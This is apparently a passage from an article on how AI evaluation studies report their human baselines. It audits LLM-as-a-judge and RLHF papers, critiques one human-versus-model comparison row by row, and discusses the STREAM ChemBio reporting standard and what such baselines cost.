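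Many papers also leave out how the model was set up. Among the papers on reasoning models whose full text the audit covered, only 21% disclosed whether reasoning was switched on. Yet an estimated 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about AI in general rather than the models tested. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any tests, so they don't know how many of these conclusions a newer or better-configured model would overturn.

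### Feedback used in training

No published audit seems to have covered papers that compare AI feedback with human feedback. The closest may be *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), which covers 49 studies of AI judges. Only three of them used the judge's scores to train a model. Thirteen had no human evaluators, and the rest had a median of three. Thirty-six of the 49 studies did not test the AI judge for bias.

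Evidence about RLHF itself is limited. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review of major RLHF papers, most of which gave no figures for inter-annotator agreement in their methods sections. Without these figures, readers can't tell whether the human labels were a strong baseline or mostly noise.

An audit of training studies would also have to check for details that matter less in other studies, such as how old the labels were and whether the annotators and the final judges had the same instructions. Lee and colleagues' comparison of RLAIF with RLHF could have had enough people, a well-described sample and a full statistical analysis, and still have compared old human labels with new AI ones.

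### One comparison, item by item

Kunilovskaya and colleagues' own comparison of people and AI shows how the checklist works in practice. Before using AI to extract details from papers, the researchers tested six models on 41 papers that described 72 labelling tasks. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had an agreement rate of 79.9% and people had one of 79.2%, which the researchers describe as comparable performance.

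| Demand | What the main text reports |
|---|---|
| Enough people and items | Twelve people and 72 tasks, with at least two people per paper. The researchers cite cost as the reason for the small set and mention no power calculation. |
| Recruitment and expertise | Authors and collaborators, from master's students to professors, all proficient in academic English. |
| Same test | The same 26 categories for both sides, but the two headline scores measure different things. |
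| Uncertainty | No confidence interval for either score. |
| Time and tools | A structured form with built-in instructions, after pilot rounds and group discussions. Labelling and settling disagreements cost about €6,300 in staff time, but there is no figure for time per paper. |
| Incentives | None described, though the authors had an obvious interest in doing the work well. |

The most serious problem is in the third row, which compares two different measures. The human figure of 79.2% is how often two people agreed with each other, while the model's 79.9% is how often it matched the final reference labels, which people had settled by discussing their disagreements. If people's errors are independent, two people who agree 79% of the time are each right about 88% of the time. Scored against the reference labels, people would probably have beaten the model by about eight points, and possibly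 by more because they had helped to make those labels.

The researchers also ran a fairer test that compared the model with the labels people had given before any discussion. The model agreed with a person 74.8% of the time, less often than two people agreed with each other. The model scored slightly higher on Krippendorff's alpha, which adjusts for agreement by chance, with an average of 0.602 compared with 0.585 for people. But the human average includes a negative value for one very rare category, and the researchers attribute that value to having too few cases. It could account for the model's lead on its own.

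Two other choices may have made the model look better. The researchers picked it as the best of six using the same 41 papers, so its score may be partly luck. They had also dropped 20 of the original 61 papers, mainly because people disagreed on how many labelling tasks the papers contained or found them too complex. The model later had to process such papers in the full audit.

The comparison supports using the model for a job that would have been too expensive for people to do. Extraction with the model cost about €5 per paper in the final dataset, while human labelling cost about €154 per paper for 41 papers. The comparison doesn't show that the model reads papers as accurately as people do. Readers can tell this only because Kunilovskaya and colleagues reported what each score measured and included the second test.

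### Cost and feasibility

Some researchers may not have time for checklists. Mei and colleagues accept that teams developing models quickly may put speed ahead of thorough reporting, but ask them to state the trade-off. They also wrote a model passage of about 160 words that covers most of the essential details of their own study. Reported figures can still be wrong, though, as the passage gives the readers' agreement on yes-or-no questions as 73%, while the methods section gives it as 81%.

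*STREAM (ChemBio)* has 28 criteria, each scored as one point, half a point or zero. Its designers consulted 23 experts, including some at AI companies, and tried to ask only for information that a team running a rigorous test would already have. When they wrote example answers, they found that many criteria needed only a few sentences. They also provide a template, which they hope could save time. Developers can leave dangerous details out of the public report if they share them with an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and that body confirms it has seen them.

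These replies deal with the cost of describing a baseline, but running a good one costs far more. In *STREAM*'s invented example of ideal reporting, 15 specialists earn $200 an hour for up to eight hours, for a total of up to $24,000 before bonuses. Their average score is 62%, with a 95% confidence interval from 52% to 72%. Even this baseline could not show whether a model that scored 70% was better than the specialists. Halving the width of the interval would take about 60 specialists and up to $96,000.

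*STREAM* allows developers to leave out a human baseline if they explain why. Valid reasons include prohibitive cost, legal limits on recruitment and evidence that models are already far better than experts. The developer must then offer another point of comparison, such as a stronger model's score or an expert panel's judgment of what score would be worrying. Comparing models only with one another is risky because each new model can make the next one's abilities look normal, even when those abilities have become dangerous.

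A *STREAM* score measures only the quality of the reporting, so a high score doesn't prove that the baseline is good. A company could test as few as three students, describe them fully and get full marks for that part of the report, though readers could then see that the comparison was weak.

It is also unclear how much a voluntary standard changes what researchers do. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three AI developers' reports from spring 2025 with *STREAM* and found noticeable differences. Those reports came out before the standard, so they don't show whether developers later followed it. The comparison also suggests that companies could easily improve by copying one another's best practices.

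An older checklist, which the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) introduced in 2022, has questions for authors about their data, annotation and ethics. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that reporting had been improving since 2018. They saw no evidence of a substantial jump when the checklist was introduced, and progress was slower afterwards. The checklist may have formalised habits that were already spreading, but the study can't show what would have happened without it. Another weakness of such checklists, according to Mei and colleagues, is that authors fill them in themselves and peer reviewers rarely check the answers.
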